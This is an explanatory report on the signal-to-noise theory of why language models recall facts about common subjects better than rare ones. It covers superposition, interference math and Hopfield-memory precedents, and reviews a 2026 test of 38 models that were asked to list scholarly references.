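# The signal-to-noise theory of factual recall in language models

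## What are factual recall and superposition?

The signal-to-noise theory of factual recall is an explanation of why language models answer questions about well-known subjects better than questions about obscure ones, and why larger models can answer questions about more obscure subjects. Factual recall means producing a fact from the model's own parameters, without searching or consulting documents. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) proposed the theory alongside a test of 38 models. The theory's central idea is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, the unwanted contribution of other stored concepts whenever the network reads one out. According to the theory, models fail to recall facts about obscure subjects because the signal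 from those facts is too weak to stand out from the interference.

### How a model completes a sentence

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes which token (a word or a fragment of a word) is likely to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies and adds to do this. During training, the model processes a large amount of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model no longer has access to the text. If it then continues "Dante was born in" with "Florence", the answer must come from the weights, because the prompt does not contain it.

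A cleaner demonstration uses facts about people who do not exist, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, then gave them openings such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". They counted the fact as memorized only if the model produced "St. Louis, MO" exactly.

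The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A billion-parameter model in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has 18 layers and a width of 1,536, so it represents each token as 1,536 numbers. Each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. Attention carries information from one token to another, while feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a layer's weights, work on one token at a time. Width grows more slowly than the parameter count because both dimensions of most weight tables scale with the width, so doubling it roughly quadruples the parameters in a layer.

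Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced where in the model a fact appears. For each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then cut connections between positions in the sentence to see which ones recall depended on. In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. For Joe Montana, the words that scored highest in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", then reaches the end of the sentence, and attention uses it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Cutting the path from the subject to the end of the sentence in the middle and upper layers lowered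 the probability of the right word by up to 60%. Because the models completed all of these prompts correctly, the experiment explains how recall succeeds but not why it fails.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes the loading step in terms of single weights. When the vector represents "Michael Jordan", that activation multiplies a row of stored weights, which loads "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, one weight holds the whole association. The operation doesn't check whether an association is true, so it loads false ones in the same way.

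### Rarity and size

The theory has to explain why recall falls as a subject gets rarer in the training data and why it rises with model size.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question (for Dante's birthplace, both Dante and Florence). The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. This is probably not because rare questions are harder, since people who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many documents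 before the deletion, which is good evidence that frequency is a cause of recall.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of their questions overall and 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects and hardly at all on the least popular, as if size lowered the popularity a subject needs, but not by much. Kandpal and colleagues did find that larger models improved on rare questions, but so slowly that good accuracy would require models many orders of magnitude larger.

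Studies from 2026 still find both regularities in newer models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured a gain of about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters across 93 open models. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty training documents as for answers that appeared in one to five.

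These comparisons move in multiples of ten because the quantities do. Concepts in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, which relates how common a concept is to its place in the ranking. If fₖ is the frequency of the k-th most common concept, then

fₖ ∝ k⁻ᶻ

where z, the Zipf exponent, is usually somewhat above 1. Smith and colleagues estimated it at 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works. With that exponent the tenth concept in the ranking is about 17 times rarer than the first, and the thousandth about 4,900 times rarer. A handful of concepts takes up much of the text and nearly all the rest sit in a very long tail, so a model that fails on rare concepts fails on most concepts.

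A logarithmic scale makes such a range manageable. Each step multiplies the quantity by ten, so the distance from 10 documents to 100 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. The base-ten logarithm, log₁₀, is the number of steps from 1, so log₁₀ of 1,000 is 3. Zipf's law becomes a straight line when both rank and frequency are plotted on this scale. Model size is also put on a logarithmic scale, because going from one billion parameters to ten billion matters far more than going from 100 billion to 109 billion.

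Accuracy cannot rise along a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100%. The usual way to respect both ends is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The curve rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.73 at x = 1, a gain of 23 points, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 between x = 4 and x = 5. The same increase in x therefore raises the curve a lot in the middle and very little at the ends.

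Li's questions, sorted into seven tiers of obscurity, follow this pattern. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold added about 7 points in the most familiar tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the most obscure. Part of this comes from Li's method, which sorted the questions by which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them. The tiers also explain why the overall trend looks very much like a straight line in the logarithm of model size. Each tier follows an S-curve that starts to climb at a different size, and averaging the seven curves produces a nearly straight line. Smith and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve whose input combines log size and log frequency.

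A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses on each token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in some or all layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* matches a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same total of 1.01 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model has 27 experts in each of four layers, with two of them active at a time, and uses only 302 million parameters on any given token. Its width is 768, half that of the dense model.

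Total parameter count appears to predict factual recall better than active parameter count. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use. The result fits poorly with any theory that ties recall to width alone, since two models of equal total size can differ in width by a factor of two. Smith and colleagues fitted their main formula to dense models, for which the total and active counts are the same.

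### Concepts as directions

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a list of 1,536 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of 1,536 dimensions. Much research on how language models work internally relies on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further a token's vector extends in that direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of such directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

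The inner product measures how much two directions overlap. We compute it by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. For vectors of length 1, the inner product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To read out a concept, we take the inner product of the current vector with the concept's direction, which gives how much of the concept is in the vector.

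This works perfectly when the directions are perpendicular, because no concept contributes to another's reading. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A width of 1,536 allows 1,536 of them, and there are many more things than that to know about.

Superposition gets around this limit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three colours represented as arrows in a plane, which has only two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The arrows have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −1/2.

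If only red is present, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the other two colours. A network can set negative readings to zero, a standard operation known as a ReLU, which leaves the correct values. If green is added at full strength, the vector becomes (1/2, √3/2), and the reading for red falls to 1/2 because green contributes −1/2. Green also reads 1/2, so both colours are still detectable, but at half their true strength. If blue is added too, the three arrows cancel and the vector is zero, just as it is when no colour is present. Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts as long as few of them are present at once.

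The modern account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had already speculated about the idea, and mathematicians had long studied compressed sensing, a closely related method for recovering a long list of numbers from a short one when most of the long list is zero. Elhage and colleagues showed a network learning superposition during training. They built very small networks that had to encode several features (their word for what this report calls concepts) in fewer numbers and then reconstruct them, and they varied how often each feature was absent. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it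 kept all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, where neighbouring arrows have an inner product of about 0.31.

Each extra feature the network represented brought a benefit but also caused interference. Rare features cause little interference because they seldom occur together. More dimensions greatly improve this tradeoff because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within some small tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A space of a few thousand dimensions therefore has room for a vast number of concepts with only slight overlap between any two.

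Elhage and colleagues cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Applying their result to factual recall takes a further step, because interference in the toy networks comes from features present at the same moment, whereas Smith and colleagues count a contribution from the other concepts the model has stored.

In the signal-to-noise account, a concept's signal gets stronger the more often the concept appears in the training data. Interference from other stored concepts forms a noise floor, which drops as the model gets larger. The model recalls the concept when its signal is above the floor. Three rival accounts start from the same two regularities, that recall improves with a concept's frequency and with model size. In the capacity-allocation account, a model with limited storage uses none of it for facts too rare to be worth storing. In the overwriting account,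 training updates from common data erase what the model learned from rare data. In the access account, the model has stored the rare fact, but ordinary questions fail to retrieve it.

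## How does the theory turn frequency into signal and capacity into noise?

Smith and colleagues build the theory from four power laws and a threshold. In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. If y ∝ x^(1/2), for example, y doubles whenever x quadruples. The theory doesn't specify the constants of proportionality, so its predictions are about the exponents. Smith and colleagues call it a signal-to-noise model inspired by superposition "rather than a derivation". Some of its steps follow from geometry or algebra, but others are assumptions, and the data are not enough to test each one separately.

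### The noise floor

Suppose a model has N_eff effective dimensions, meaning N_eff independent directions in which it can encode facts, and that each concept i gets a random direction, a vector vᵢ of length 1. The inner product of vᵢ and vⱼ, written ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is how far vⱼ extends along vᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of vⱼ's extensions along N_eff perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random vector favours none of the axes, so each gets an equal share on average:

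average of ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩² = 1/N_eff

The typical overlap is the square root of this, 1/√N_eff. It comes to 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

A trained network's directions aren't random, but their average overlap can't be much lower than that of random directions. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) applies the Welch bound, a result from 1974, to memories of this kind. If M vectors of length 1 share N dimensions and M is larger than N, their average squared overlap is at least (M − N)/(N(M − 1)). For 100,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00099, and random directions give 0.001. A network can still spread the overlap unevenly, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did by giving the two most important features perpendicular directions. If a language model did this for its most frequent concepts, the rare ones would have more than the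 average overlap.

Smith and colleagues write the reading for concept i as

rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. They then set the noise floor at 1/√N_eff.

That is the size of a single term in the sum. Overlaps are negative as often as positive, so they partly cancel, and K of them typically add up to √K times the size of one. With K competing concepts of strength 1, the noise is therefore

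noise = √(K/N_eff)

Pence and colleagues find the same growth for items stored on top of one another. In their example, 1,000 items in 128 dimensions give a signal-to-noise ratio of √(128/1,000), or about 0.36. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the total interference also depends on the number and strength of active competitors, and offer 1/√N_eff as a rough scaling.

If K stays the same as models grow, omitting it changes only a constant. But if a model with ten times the dimensions also has ten times the active competitors, K/N_eff doesn't change and the larger model gains nothing. The theory therefore requires the number of competitors to grow more slowly than the number of dimensions.

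### Where frequency comes in

Frequency appears nowhere in the readout equation. Every vector has length 1, so the first term equals 1 for a common concept and for a rare one alike. Smith and colleagues add frequency by hand, by assuming that the signal strength of a concept with frequency f is

s = f^β_s

The signal exponent β_s sets how quickly the signal grows with a concept's frequency. A concept has to appear twice as often to double its signal if β_s is 1, and four times as often if β_s is 1/2. Smith and colleagues chose a power law as the simplest form that has no built-in scale.

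It is easy to write an equation that includes frequency from the start. Let the model store each concept j with strength sⱼ, so that its memory is the sum of all the vectors sⱼvⱼ. Reading along vᵢ then gives

rᵢ = sᵢ + Σ sⱼ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

and the noise is √(Σsⱼ²/N_eff). Frequency now affects the noise as well as the signal, and the most common concepts interfere the most.

This version also shows when we can ignore the number of competitors. Under Zipf's law with exponent z (which Smith and colleagues write as α_Z), the k-th most common concept has strength k^(−zβ_s) relative to the most common one. The sum of the squared strengths is then

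1 + 2^(−2zβ_s) + 3^(−2zβ_s) + …

which stays finite however many concepts we add, provided that 2zβ_s is greater than 1. At the estimated z of 1.23, β_s has to be above 0.41. At β_s = 1/2, the whole endless list of concepts contributes only about five times as much to the sum as the most common concept does alone. The floor is then a constant divided by √N_eff, as Smith and colleagues have it, even if every stored concept interferes with every reading. Below 0.41 the sum keeps growing, and the floor depends on how many concepts the model has stored.

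We have no strong theoretical reason to expect a particular value of β_s. If every appearance of a concept added the same amount to the weights, β_s would be 1. But a language model learns less from a sentence it already predicts well, which should make the signal grow more slowly. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) includes a storage rule, similar to the widely used training algorithm Adam, that gives the same weight to every item seen at least once. That rule corresponds to β_s = 0 in the notation of Smith and colleagues, so a concept's frequency would have no effect on its signal.

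### A toy case

If a model has 1,000 effective dimensions and 100 competitors of strength 1 are active whenever it reads out a concept, the noise is √(100/1,000), or about 0.32. Suppose the signal is the square root of the concept's frequency relative to the competitors'. A concept a quarter as common as the competitors then has a signal of 0.5, above the noise, while one that is one twenty-fifth as common has a signal of 0.2, below it. The threshold is a relative frequency of 0.1, where the signal equals the noise.

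With 10,000 dimensions and the same 100 competitors, the noise falls to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.01, so the model can recall concepts ten times rarer. If the larger model had 1,000 active competitors, though, the noise would return to 0.32 and the threshold to 0.1.

With Smith and colleagues' floor, which amounts to a single competitor, the thresholds would be 0.001 and 0.0001. Both are a hundred times lower, but the larger model can still recall concepts ten times rarer than the smaller one can. The theory can therefore predict how recall changes with model size without predicting which concepts a given model can recall.

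### The threshold frequency

In general, a model recalls a concept if f^β_s is greater than 1/√N_eff. Solving for f gives the threshold frequency, the lowest at which recall succeeds:

f* ∝ N_eff^(−1/(2β_s))

Nobody can count a model's effective dimensions directly, so Smith and colleagues assume another power law, N_eff ∝ P^γ_e, where P is the number of parameters and the capacity exponent γ_e is at most 1. Substituting it gives

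f* ∝ P^(−γ_e/(2β_s))

The algebra is sound, but both of the exponents in this formula come from assumptions.

If N_eff is the model's width, γ_e is about 0.40. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) infers that parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so width grows as parameter count to the power 1/2.52, or about 0.40. (The paper also reports squared overlaps of roughly one over the width in the output layers of real models.) Smith and colleagues treat 0.40 as a lower bound because depth probably adds capacity too.

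Another reason to expect a higher γ_e is that a model stores its facts in tables of weights, which have many more entries than vectors. Pence and colleagues proved that in their design, where a memory has d^p entries, the interference from N stored items is √((N − 1)/d^p). A square table of weights corresponds to p = 2. With a width of 1,536 and about 100 stored items, the noise would be 0.26 in a vector but only 0.0065 in a table. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) studies a table of this kind that links random vectors for countries to random vectors for their capitals. If language models store facts in a similar way, N_eff could grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters, and γ_e would be close to 1. This would also fit Li's finding that the total parameter count of mixture-of-experts models predicts recall better than the active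 count does.

The power law for N_eff probably fails in very small models. Smith and colleagues found that the smallest models fill in a template instead of recalling references imperfectly, as if they had almost no effective dimensions.

### How many concepts clear the threshold

Zipf's law turns the threshold frequency into a rank. Setting the signal of the k-th most common concept, which is proportional to k^(−zβ_s), equal to 1/√N_eff gives the critical rank k*, the position of the last concept the model can recall:

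k* ∝ N_eff^(1/(2zβ_s)) ∝ P^(γ_e/(2zβ_s))

If β_s is again 1/2 and interference from the whole Zipf list is included, a model with 1,000 dimensions recalls roughly the 75 most common concepts, and one with 10,000 dimensions recalls about 490. The tenfold increase in dimensions lowers the threshold frequency by a factor of ten, but the number of recalled concepts grows only 6.5 times because z is above 1, which makes frequency drop faster than rank rises.

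The effect of a tenfold increase in parameters depends heavily on the two unknown exponents. With z = 1.23, the theory gives these results:

| γ_e | β_s | Threshold frequency divided by | Recalled concepts multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Smith and colleagues use γ_e = β_s = 1 as a point of reference, but they don't present these values as estimates.

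The recalled fraction Q is k* divided by M, the number of factual concepts in the training data. If M is the same for all models, Q grows with P at the same rate as k*. Q weights every concept equally, however rarely anyone asks about it, so a model with a low Q could still answer most of the questions it gets.

### From single concepts to topics

The frequency of a single fact in a model's training data is usually unknown. Smith and colleagues instead use the publication count S, the number of scholarly works on a topic, and assume that the k-th most common concept within a topic has frequency

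fₖ = c₀ · S^δ · k^(−z)

where c₀ is a constant. The exponent δ describes how much a larger literature reinforces each fact in it. If δ were 1, doubling the number of publications would double the mentions of every fact. Smith and colleagues take δ to be below 1, because new papers mostly introduce new facts.

Putting this frequency into the threshold condition and solving for k gives

k* ∝ S^(δ/z) · N_eff^(1/(2zβ_s))

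The signal exponent β_s has dropped out of the power of S. Publication count and rank both act on the signal through frequency, so a rise in one offsets a rise in the other in the same way whatever β_s is. The recalled fraction becomes

Q ∝ P^(γ_e/(2zβ_s)) · S^(δ/z)

This last step treats M, now the number of facts in the topic, as a constant, even though the reason for taking δ below 1 was that a larger literature contains more facts. Suppose δ is 1/2 and quadrupling the literature doubles both the mentions of each fact and the number of facts. The model can then recall 1.76 times as many facts, but the topic contains twice as many, so the recalled fraction falls by 12%. Smith and colleagues concede that S mixes the number of facts with how often each appears, and that their model doesn't separate the two. This inconsistency matters less for their experiment than for the formula, because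 they asked each model for only ten references per topic. A model that can recall more works should be better able to list ten, even if it can recall a smaller share of the literature.

### From the recalled fraction to a score

The formula for Q can exceed 1, but a recall score can't. Smith and colleagues therefore pass the logarithm of Q through the logistic curve:

quality = σ(a · log₁₀Q + b)

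where a and b are constants to fit. The logarithm turns the product of powers into a sum, which gives the formula they test:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀P + β · log₁₀S + γ)

The slope for model size is α = aγ_e/(2zβ_s), and the slope for publication count is β = aδ/z. The constant γ contains all the remaining terms and is unrelated to γ_e.

A fit can only measure these two slopes, not the separate exponents behind them. Their ratio is more informative, because a and z cancel:

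α/β = γ_e/(2β_sδ)

In Smith and colleagues' fit, this ratio is about 3.2. Since γ_e is at most 1, β_sδ is at most 0.16 if the theory is right. A thousandfold increase in publications would then at most triple a given fact's signal. Either the signal grows very slowly with frequency, or frequency grows very slowly with publication count. The first possibility would be a problem for the theory because, if β_s is below 0.41, the noise floor depends on how many concepts the model stores, and the derivation leaves that number out.

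Smith and colleagues say that the superposition account motivates the logistic curve but that they did not derive the curve from it; they chose it for convenience. The curve implies that the odds of success, quality/(1 − quality), grow as a power of Q, so each doubling of Q multiplies the odds by the same factor.

### What Gaussian noise would give

The interference leads to a different curve. It is the sum of many small, roughly independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it should follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Let Φ(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. If a model recalls a concept whenever its reading is above the noise floor, the chance of success is

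Φ(SNR − 1)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This is exactly one half at the threshold. Concepts slightly below it sometimes succeed, because their interference happens to be positive, and concepts slightly above it sometimes fail. The weights don't change after training, so we can think of this chance as the share of equally frequent concepts that the model recalls.

Answering a question is usually harder than clearing a fixed bar, since the right answer has to beat every alternative. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out this case for networks that store a sequence of symbols as a sum of random vectors. With M symbols stored in N neurons, their signal-to-noise ratio is √(N/M), which is the same as in the toy case. For two candidates, the chance that the right one has the higher reading is

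Φ(SNR/√2)

because the noise in the difference between two readings is √2 times the noise in one. For D candidates it is

∫ φ(h) · Φ(h + SNR)^(D−1) dh

Here φ is the height of the bell curve and h is the noise in the right answer's reading. Each of the D − 1 wrong candidates must have a lower reading, so the second factor is raised to the power D − 1. The formula matched Frady and colleagues' simulations for several ways of encoding the symbols.

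Evaluating the three formulas shows how much the task matters:

| SNR | Reading above the floor | Best of 2 candidates | Best of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 76% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 41% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A signal equal to the noise is almost useless for picking one answer out of a thousand. The chance of success reaches one half only at a ratio of about 3.2. In the toy model with 1,000 dimensions, the signal would have to be about 1, so a concept would need to be as common as its competitors and not merely a tenth as common. (This assumes that the competitors are not among the possible answers, since a weaker concept would nearly always lose to them.)

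Adding still more candidates makes less difference. Frady and colleagues give an approximation for the ratio that keeps the error rate down to a small value ε:

SNR² ≈ 4[ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)]

For an error rate of 1%, it gives a ratio of 6.6 with a thousand candidates and 8.4 with a million. Having more candidates therefore raises the threshold but has little effect on how it changes with model size. The exponents stay the same, and the toy model can still recall concepts about ten times rarer with 10,000 dimensions than with 1,000.

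The shape of the curve does change. With two candidates and Gaussian noise, doubling the ratio from 3 to 6 cuts the failure rate from 1.7% to about 0.001%. Under the logistic formula, doubling the ratio only multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so failures become rare much more slowly. But a topic contains concepts of very different frequencies, and averaging many steep curves produces a shallow one, as it did with the seven tiers of Li's questions, so topic averages can't easily distinguish Gaussian noise from a logistic link. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with the logistic form but don't uniquely support it.

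### The same argument in older memory models

Physicists and neuroscientists used this kind of analysis on artificial memories decades before language models. The best-known example is the Hopfield network, introduced in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which built on associative memories from the 1970s. The network has N units, each on or off, and a memory is a pattern of N such values. The same connections between units store all the memories. To recall one, the network starts from a partial or damaged version, and each unit repeatedly switches on or off according to the total input it gets from the others. Hopfield's example of a memory was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Hopfield wrote that an ideal memory could retrieve it even from "Vannier, (1941)".

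Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, sets out the calculation in modern notation, with units that are either 1 or −1. When the network is in one of its p stored patterns, the input to each unit is a signal of size 1 towards the correct value, plus crosstalk from the other patterns with a variance of about p/N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √(N/p), as in the toy case. Hopfield's original units were either 0 or 1, which doubles the variance. For 10 patterns in 100 units, Hopfield calculated an error rate of 0.91% per unit, and so a 40% chance that all 100 would be right. In simulations, all 100 were right 60% of the time. With 15 patterns, about half of the memories stayed nearly intact and the rest turned into something quite different. Hopfield concluded that a network can hold about 0.15N memories before errors become severe.

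Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later derived a limit of 0.138N for large networks storing random patterns. The simple signal-to-noise estimate can't produce this number because it ignores feedback between errors. At the limit, it predicts that only about 0.4% of the units in a stored pattern are unstable. But each wrong unit adds noise to the inputs of the others and causes more errors, and just past the limit all the memories fail together. The readout in Smith and colleagues' theory is a single step, so it has no such feedback.

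Language models lose rare facts and keep common ones, rather than losing everything at once. Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii (2012), in *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model*, got this milder behaviour by weighting each pattern by its frequency. The network can then take in any number of patterns without collapsing, but it recalls only those whose weight is above a critical value. If one pattern has twice the weight of the others, which are all weighted equally, the network can still recall it with about 0.8N patterns stored, nearly six times the usual limit.

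This is the closest precedent for the theory of Smith and colleagues, who don't cite it. In an earlier signal-to-noise estimate, which Karandashev and colleagues compare with their own results, the critical weight is √(2 ln N/N) when the squared weights sum to 1. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, this is the same 1/√N floor. Fixing the sum of the squares also accounts for the number and strength of the competitors, which Smith and colleagues leave out.

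The critical ranks agree too. When the weight of a pattern is one over its rank, the estimate gives a last recalled rank of

(1/π) · √(3N/ln N)

or about 7 patterns for 1,000 units and 18 for 10,000. Karandashev and colleagues' simulations with up to 25,000 units were in good agreement with their theory, which gives nearly the same ranks. In Smith and colleagues' notation, these weights mean that zβ_s = 1, and their formula makes k* grow as √N_eff, again the same apart from the logarithm.

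The precedent supports the step from signal strength to a threshold, but not the step from frequency to signal strength. In Karandashev and colleagues' network, the signal is proportional to frequency by design, because each appearance of a pattern adds 1 to its weight. In a language model, the relation between frequency and signal strength depends on training. Smith and colleagues could not measure it because they had no access to the training data of the models they tested.

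## What did the test on 38 language models find?

In May 2026 Smith and colleagues published a test of the formula in which they asked language models for lists of scholarly references. Each reference contains several facts (a title, authors, a year, a journal and usually an identifier), and software can check thousands of references against the correct versions in public databases.

### The topics and the prompt

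The test used 24 topics, four from each of six subject areas, ranging from a broad field to a narrow question. In education, the topics were "Education", with 5.9 million works in OpenAlex, "Girls education" with 71,707, "School dropout" with 19,413 and "School dropout prevention in rural areas" with 32. The largest topic overall was "Energy", with 8.6 million works.

Every model received the same prompt for every topic, which asked for ten different relevant references in a standard citation format and nothing else. Most models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Models that reason at length before answering don't support this setting, so they ran in their default mode.

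Smith and colleagues requested 9,120 references and received 8,913. The smallest models caused most of the shortfall, but GPT-5 Nano also refused to answer on biometric voter registration, and DeepSeek V3 returned nothing on school dropout. After removing titles that a model had repeated within a topic, the researchers had 8,829 references.

The main fit uses 3,661 of these, from 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The dense models come from the Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and Mistral families. The other 22 runs cover mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models and closed models of unpublished size. Three Qwen models appear twice among the 38, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off.

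### Scoring and checking

SourceVerify, an online service, looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of digital identifiers, and compared the fields one by one. Title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, authors 0.20, and year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field scores 1, an abbreviated one 0.75, a partial match 0.5, a field the service can't confirm 0, and a contradicted field −1. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields the model supplied, and a negative average is set to 0.

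A reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.6. Partly correct references get some credit, but an invented reference can too if it happens to resemble a real one.

The language model Kimi K2 scored each reference's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). Recall quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Kimi K2 is one of the 38 models in the test, though not one of the 16 in the main fit. Two human raters agreed with it on 96.3% of ratings when the choice was between relevant and irrelevant. Their agreement on the three-way scale was much weaker (0.39 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance), because they often disagreed about what counts as partly relevant. This matters little for the main result, because counting partly relevant references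 as fully relevant barely changes the quality of the fit.

Four human reviewers also checked SourceVerify on 288 references and agreed with it in 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, the paper was real but SourceVerify had failed to confirm it, and each reference contained at least one error, such as a wrong year or a missing coauthor. None of the 136 rated references that SourceVerify certified as real was fabricated. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false certification could still be as high as about 2%, which is too low to affect the results much. The check tested only SourceVerify's verdicts on whether papers exist, not the field-by-field score used in the fit.

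Matthew Smith, one of the paper's five authors, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. Smith and colleagues disclose this, and they excluded Smith's ratings from the validation, which the other four authors carried out. Those four are not outsiders, though, and Smith designed the study and ran the verifications. Smith's financial interest is a reason to overstate the service's accuracy, but not to favour a particular slope for model size or topic frequency. The scripts and the reference-level data for the open models are public, so others can redo the main analysis. No revised version or published critique of the paper appears to have come out by early December 2026.

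### The fitted formula

The best fit to the 384 combinations of 16 models and 24 topics is

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

with P in billions of parameters. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, is 0.599. Model size alone accounts for 42.1% of the variation, and publication count adds 17.8%. Every model answered on every topic, so the two inputs are unrelated by design and each share is easy to interpret. Topic frequency accounts for less even though it covers a much wider range, more than five powers of ten against 2.6 for model size.

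The data only weakly support an S-shaped logistic curve. A straight-line formula with the same two inputs has an R² of 0.566, about three percentage points lower than the logistic curve's.

Part of the unexplained 40% comes from differences between models of equal size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 with reasoning off. Llama models tend to score above the overall trend, and Gemma and Qwen models below it. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps to training procedure and data, which neither P nor S captures.

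They also tried a simpler measure, based only on whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. The R² was almost the same, at 0.604, with a larger coefficient for size (2.08) and a similar one for publication count (0.52). They take this as a sign that the unexplained variation is real and doesn't come from the scoring.

The comparison shows that the result doesn't depend on the details of the scoring rule. But it can't rule out chance, because both measures average the same ten or fewer references per topic. If each of ten references independently had a 50% chance of being right, the averages would scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.16. The actual scatter in the middle third of the fit's predictions is 0.18, so a large part of it could come from having so few references.

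### How many independent observations there are

The published standard errors, 0.09 for the size coefficient and 0.04 for the topic coefficient, are calculated as if the 384 combinations were independent, which they aren't. A model with unusually good training data does better on all 24 topics, and a topic with a few very famous papers is easier for all 16 models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for this would widen the intervals, and they describe their uncertainties as descriptive only.

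The effect of size remains clear after the correction. A fit to only the 16 models' average scores has an R² of 0.79 and shows quality rising by 0.255 for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 0.035. That error is 14% of the slope, compared with 6% for the published coefficient.

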